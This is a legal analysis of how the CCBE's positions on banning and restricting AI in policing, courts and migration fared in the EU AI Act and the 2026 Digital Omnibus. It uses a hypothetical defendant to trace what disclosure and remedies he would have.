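In its September 2025 reply to the Commission's consultation on the high-risk rules, the CCBE gave predictive policing and the assessment of reoffending risk as examples from policing. It classed both as completely high-risk, with no exemption, and said of each that it had previously called for a ban. It justified its answers largely with sentences from the 2022 joint statement.

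In these answers the CCBE accepted the law as it stands, which a consultation on classification more or less required. But the answers are less precise than those it gave about courts. The CCBE did not say which predictive tools Article 5(1)(d) already bans, so a reader could think that all of them are high-risk rather than banned. It put predictive policing under point 6(a), which in the final Act concerns potential victims, not offenders. It also said nothing specific about predictions based on places, the topic on which a clear request to the Commission would have been most useful.

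The Commission also asked for examples of AI practices that deserved a new ban. The CCBE declined to give any, saying that such a fundamental question needed a separate, more thorough consultation. It also complained that the time allowed was too short. Both complaints are reasonable, but the CCBE could have attached the detailed case for wider bans it already had from 2021 and 2022.

### Social scoring and welfare

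The Commission's draft banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, and only if the score led to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that was unjustified or disproportionate. The CCBE wanted the ban to cover companies as well. It feared that a broad reading of the two conditions could nullify the ban. Pingen reports that the German Bar Association made a similar criticism of their wording.

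The lawmakers granted the first request. Article 5(1)(c) no longer mentions public authorities, and recital 31 refers to scoring by "public or private actors". One of the European Commission's examples of a prohibited practice is a private credit agency using unrelated personal characteristics to decide whether someone should get a housing loan.

Both conditions still remain, and either is enough for a ban. The Commission's examples of permitted scoring partly support the CCBE's fear. The police may score people using data about their social behaviour from many contexts, if the data are relevant to fighting crime and the consequences are justified and proportionate. Authorities may also use data on behaviour in refugee camps to decide on resettlement or employment. However, the Commission expects providers and deployers to show that their scoring is legitimate when a supervisor checks it.

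Deleting the conditions could have banned ordinary credit scoring and car insurers' discounts for careful driving, because the rest of the clause describes the evaluation of people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. A ban on all social scoring would have needed a narrower definition of scoring, which the CCBE did not propose.

The CCBE asked lawmakers to limit AI systems that violate people's access to social rights and benefits. It pointed to discriminatory profiling of unemployed people and harm to people with disabilities. Point 5 of Annex III classifies as high-risk those systems used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and the social scoring ban can also apply to them.

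### Biometric identification

Biometric identification compares a person's face or other physical features with a database to establish who they are. The CCBE said that this should not take place until full compliance with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights could be guaranteed. It noted that the technology often makes serious errors, but it thought more accurate and more widespread systems would be more dangerous, because they would leave people less anonymity in public places.

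The CCBE did not say who would decide whether compliance was guaranteed, or by what test. It wrote that widespread identification posed serious risks unless the authorities used it proportionately for an aim such as public safety, which suggests that the CCBE could accept some uses.

The Act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. The police may use it to search for certain victims of crime and missing persons, to prevent certain threats to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate or identify suspects of listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country decides whether to allow any of these uses, and must pass a law to do so.

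Recitals 34 to 36 set out the safeguards. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and only for a limited time and in a limited area. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use. In an emergency the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. Nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of a match.

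These conditions address proportionality, one of the CCBE's concerns, but they protect anonymity less. Even with a judge's authorisation, using a camera to find one suspect means scanning the faces of everyone who walks past.

The rules are looser for identification from recorded footage. According to a 2024 note from the Council of the European Union, such systems are high-risk, and the police need authorisation to use them but may obtain it up to 48 hours afterwards. The police may not use them for searches without any link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. The CCBE had not distinguished between live and recorded images, but the German Bar Association had criticised the draft for banning only real-time identification and only for law enforcement.

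The CCBE had also supported the EU data protection bodies' call to ban automated recognition of human features in public places and systems that use biometric data to sort people into groups. The Act bans systems that use such data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The police may still sort lawfully acquired images by features such as hair or eye colour. The ban on emotion recognition applies only at work and in education, so it does not stop the police from using such systems in the street.

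### Borders and migration

The request for a ban or moratorium at borders came from the CCBE's Migration Committee, according to Novák's interview in the CCBE newsletter. The position paper refers to facial recognition, profiling and predictive tools in migration management, including forced returns. The CCBE argued that these tools may violate privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and the right to seek asylum, and that they worsen an existing imbalance of power. It wanted authorities to stop using automated technologies until an independent assessment established that they complied with international human rights standards.

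The lawmakers did not adopt a moratorium. Point 7 of Annex III classes four kinds of system as high-risk, in so far as other laws permit them:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessments of the security, health or irregular migration risk that a person poses
- tools that help to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except for checks on travel documents

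The ban on crime prediction gives migrants limited protection because it applies only to criminal offences, and the European Commission excludes administrative ones. Where overstaying a visa is only an administrative offence, the ban therefore probably does not cover a system that predicts whether a traveller will overstay.

In December 2022, before the Parliament had settled its position, more than 160 organisations signed Statewatch's *The EU Artifical Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*, a joint appeal for stronger protection of migrants in the Act. The final text does not require the independent assessment that the CCBE wanted. Under the procedure in Annex VI, the provider of a border system checks for itself whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. Public authorities must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but they do this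 themselves, and the Council of the European Union described the duty as "relatively easy to comply with".

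## Disclosure, evidence and remedies for defendants and their lawyers

The Act allows many of the police and court systems that the CCBE wanted to ban, so defendants will have to challenge their use case by case. In its 2021 position paper, the CCBE observed that authorities do not usually tell the people concerned how a risk algorithm works, so an accused person cannot contest its predictions. It therefore asked for rules on disclosure and evidence in addition to bans.

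### What the CCBE wanted for the defence

The CCBE wanted the parties or their lawyers to have access to an AI tool whenever a decision might rest on its output, and to be able to assess its characteristics, its data and the relevance of its results. It said courts should use machine-learning software only if someone can still verify how the software reached a result and separate its contribution from the judge's own thinking. It also wanted Article 13, on transparency, to state that AI systems in the justice system must not obstruct a fair trial or violate the rights of the defence.

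In its 2024 comments on digital justice, the CCBE also said courts should use AI tools outside the deliberation phase and give the parties reasonable time to discuss the results. Without such a rule, a judge could consult a tool while writing the judgment, and the parties could respond only on appeal, if at all.

The CCBE did not specify what access to a tool involves. A lawyer might get the output with a short explanation, run the tool with different inputs, or inspect the source code and training data. For a lawyer without technical staff, running the tool is probably the most useful, because changing only the client's address, for example, would show whether the address affects the score. Training data for a police tool may contain other people's criminal records, so access to it would need limits that the CCBE did not discuss.

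The position paper is inconsistent about evidence. In the summary, the CCBE says courts should not treat AI outputs in themselves as evidence, which does not rule out an output that an expert explains or other evidence confirms. Later, the CCBE says courts should never admit the outputs of police AI systems and should remove them from the file.

The absolute version of the rule goes too far because it would also exclude output that helps the defendant. For example, police software may find the defendant's face in footage from another town at the time of the offence. It is easier to defend the CCBE's separate demand that police and courts disregard any output nobody can sufficiently explain.

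In its 2025 consultation reply, the CCBE limited its objection to predictive and risk assessment tools but extended it to earlier stages of a case. It said the police should never use such tools' outputs to justify an arrest, let alone submit them in criminal proceedings. Its reasons were commercial secrecy and the opacity of neural networks. The objection is convincing when the outputs are used to prove guilt, because a risk score is not evidence that the defendant committed the offence.

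### Equality of arms

Equality of arms, part of the right to a fair trial, means that each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage compared with its opponent. In 2024, the CCBE gave the example of a prosecution office that can analyse huge data sets while the defence cannot.

Suppose the police seize phones containing two million messages, and the prosecutor's software selects 200 that look incriminating. The defence lawyer receives a full copy but has no comparable software and only two weeks to prepare. The prosecutor has disclosed everything, yet a message that supports the defendant's account may be among the 1,999,800 that nobody has read. The lawyer needs more time, similar software or money for an expert. In its 2021 paper, the CCBE pointed out this imbalance but did not ask for public funding to correct it.

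The CCBE gave a real example from Belgium, where a law created a central database of court judgments. The judiciary can use more powerful AI search engines on it and develop its own tools, but lawyers cannot, because the law forbids the bulk downloads they would need. Two Belgian bar associations asked the Constitutional Court to annul the law. The example is an imperfect fit for equality of arms, because that principle concerns the parties to a case and the CCBE did not say whether prosecutors share the judiciary's access.

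Small law firms can now buy AI tools that search large case files, so the gap may be narrower than in 2021. That depends on whether they can afford the tools and use them without exposing client data.

### One defendant under the final Act

Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply, the police arrest a man called Adam for burglary. Their software rates him as very likely to reoffend, based on his age, address, contacts and previous convictions. The prosecutor quotes the rating when asking a judge to detain Adam until trial. Because the tool uses his convictions as well as his personal details, the ban on crime prediction probably does not cover it, and it is a high-risk system.

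Under Article 13, the provider must give the police instructions that set out the tool's purpose, accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If the tool overrates young men, the instructions may include that. But Article 13 is meant for deployers and gives Adam no right to read the instructions. The lawmakers did not add the CCBE's fair-trial clause. They instead acknowledged in Recital 59 that suspects may struggle to obtain meaningful information about police AI systems and to challenge the results in court.

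Under Article 27, the police must report the results of their fundamental rights assessment to the market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises compliance. They do not have to send Adam a copy. Most public bodies must also enter a summary of their assessment in an EU database of high-risk systems, but the police are exempt.

Adam's lawyer will not find the tool in the public part of that database either. Article 49(4) puts systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a "secure non-public section" (Springlex, 2024), which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even there, the provider need not describe the tool's data and operating logic. AI systems for courts, under point 8 of Annex III, are in the public part. A public entry stating that a police force uses software to estimate reoffending would reveal little that could help criminals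 avoid detection, though secrecy makes sense for details that would.

Article 26 generally requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. For the police, it refers instead to the 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement. That directive requires the police to give general information about their processing of personal data, but not specifically about AI, and lets states delay, restrict or omit some of it to protect an investigation. Adam knows about the tool because the prosecutor quoted its rating. If the police had used it only to decide whom to watch, he might never have found out.

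Article 26 also requires the police to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Many criminal cases last longer than that, so Adam's lawyer should ask early for the logs to be preserved.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This is the Act's most useful provision for Adam, but it covers decisions that the deployer takes, and the deployer here is the police. Adam can argue that it covers the arrest if the police relied on the rating. A claim about the detention order is much weaker, because the judge orders the detention, unless the court used the tool itself. EU or national law may also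 restrict the right. Article 86 gives less than the CCBE wanted because it does not let a lawyer examine the tool.

Finally, Adam can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 if he believes someone has broken the Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision. It can order the police or the provider to correct the system, but it cannot release Adam or exclude the rating from his case.

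The CCBE's last transparency demand, to delete an exemption for law enforcement, would not have helped him. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50, formerly Article 52 of the draft) does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report offences. The EU's data protection bodies called this exemption too broad and wanted stronger safeguards for prevention and detection than for investigation. The lawmakers kept the exemption and added a reference to safeguards for third parties.

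Adam never interacted with the rating tool, so the duty would not have applied to it anyway. The exemption matters more for an undercover chatbot that poses as a drug buyer, which would be useless if it identified itself. After an arrest, the defence needs to know that software conducted the conversation, for instance to argue that it incited the offence, but Article 50 does not require the police to tell them.

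### Why the rules of evidence stayed national

National law, not the Act, governs whether courts may admit AI outputs and how much weight to give them, within the limits of the European Convention on Human Rights and EU law. For Adam, the EU's 2012 directive on the right to information in criminal proceedings is probably more useful than the AI Act. It entitles an arrested person or their lawyer to documents held by the authorities that are essential for challenging the detention. Adam's lawyer can argue that these include the rating and the instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to give the police. The directive is unlikely to cover the source code and training data, because the provider usually holds them.

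There are good reasons to leave admissibility to national law. Some countries let judges weigh almost any evidence freely, while others rely more on rules of exclusion, so a single EU rule would have different effects in each. The European Court of Human Rights sets no general rules on admissibility and instead asks whether the proceedings as a whole were fair. The EU can adopt only minimum rules on criminal procedure, and only as far as cross-border cooperation requires. Judges can also distinguish a transcript that anyone can check against the recording from a reoffending score that nobody can check.

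But a judge can do this only if the parties know that AI produced the evidence and can find out how. An EU rule could require prosecutors to disclose any AI output they rely on, with the provider's instructions, while leaving admissibility to the national court. This would give the defence much of what the CCBE wanted without excluding evidence that clears a defendant.

### Confidentiality between lawyers and clients

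In his 2021 newsletter interview for the CCBE, Jiří Novák said that the position paper emphasised the principle of a fair trial, "including lawyer-client confidentiality", but the Spanish bar's translation of the paper contains no demand about such confidentiality. The CCBE said in its May 2023 statement that the use of AI in justice and law enforcement should not undermine confidential communication between lawyers and clients, but it did not propose any wording for the Act.

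Article 78 of the Act requires supervisors to protect a different kind of confidential information, such as trade secrets, source code and details of criminal proceedings. This may hinder the defence, because a supervisor can cite the article when refusing to give a lawyer the provider's documentation.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates in Article 2(7) that EU law on privacy and the confidentiality of communications applies to personal data processed in connection with the AI Act. This keeps existing protection but adds none. If police software searches a suspect's phone, for example, the Act does not specifically require it to filter out messages to a lawyer. The suspect must rely on the European Convention, the EU Charter and national rules on professional secrecy.

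Lawyers can also endanger confidentiality themselves. In its October 2025 guide to generative AI, the CCBE warned that developers may retrain a model on what users type into it, so a lawyer may unknowingly expose a client's information.

### Liability for harm

In 2021, the CCBE regretted that the Commission's draft contained no rules on liability. It wanted specific EU provisions for AI rather than an amended Product Liability Directive, the law that makes producers pay for harm from defective products. Some countries disputed whether software was a product, and product liability laws usually did not cover intangible or purely financial losses. The CCBE also wanted lawmakers to consider who should be liable, when the burden of proof should shift and whether to make insurance compulsory.

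In 2024 the EU took the course that the CCBE had opposed and adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a person's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

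The new directive still resolves several of the CCBE's questions. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

The directive would do little for Adam if he spent three months in custody because of a faulty rating. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost liberty or lost wages on their own. He would have to seek compensation from the state, which the European Convention guarantees only if the detention was unlawful, and an acquittal does not establish that. The CCBE was therefore right that product liability would leave gaps, although the withdrawn directive would not clearly have filled this one.

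### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the CCBE (2026) commented on it on 27 March. The CCBE complained about short consultation periods and the lack of an impact assessment, but this time it also addressed particular articles and had some success.

The CCBE's clearest success concerned sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, which developers may need to test a system for bias. The CCBE wanted to restore the condition that this data be processed only when strictly necessary, and to require compliance with all the "provisions" of data protection law, not only its "safeguards". The final Article 4a does both. However, it also extends the permission to process such data to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk, although this extension had worried the CCBE. The EU's data protection bodies also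 gave an opinion on the proposal, so the CCBE cannot claim sole credit.

The CCBE also opposed the Commission's plan to abolish registration for systems that providers exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3). It argued that a tool for sorting documents or prioritising cases can influence how a court sees the evidence and when it decides, even if the provider calls the tool procedural. Registration is still required, but providers now have to supply less information, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Authorities can also ask to see a provider's written reasons for claiming the exemption. The CCBE defended registration as a way to provide public transparency, but did not mention that the public cannot see entries for police systems.

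The CCBE wanted providers and deployers, which it pointed out include courts, to remain responsible for ensuring that their staff understood AI well enough. The new Article 4 requires them only to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, not to guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. A court could perhaps comply by offering a course without checking what the judges had learned. The oversight duty in Article 26 is stricter, but it does not apply until December 2027.

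The CCBE said it understood the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties but warned that courts and police forces were already using AI. It supported the data protection bodies' suggestion to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Lawmakers instead moved all the duties in Articles 8 to 27 for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The postponement does not cover Articles 49, 85 and 86, but it does cover Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on that classification, so a defendant probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

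By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that lawmakers used the Omnibus to postpone the requirements instead of correcting them. If she is right about the burden, the delay relieves providers only temporarily, while defendants go without the safeguards until it ends.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities. If the tool that rated Adam first went on sale in November 2027, its provider might have had no duty under Article 13 to write the instructions his lawyer wants to see.
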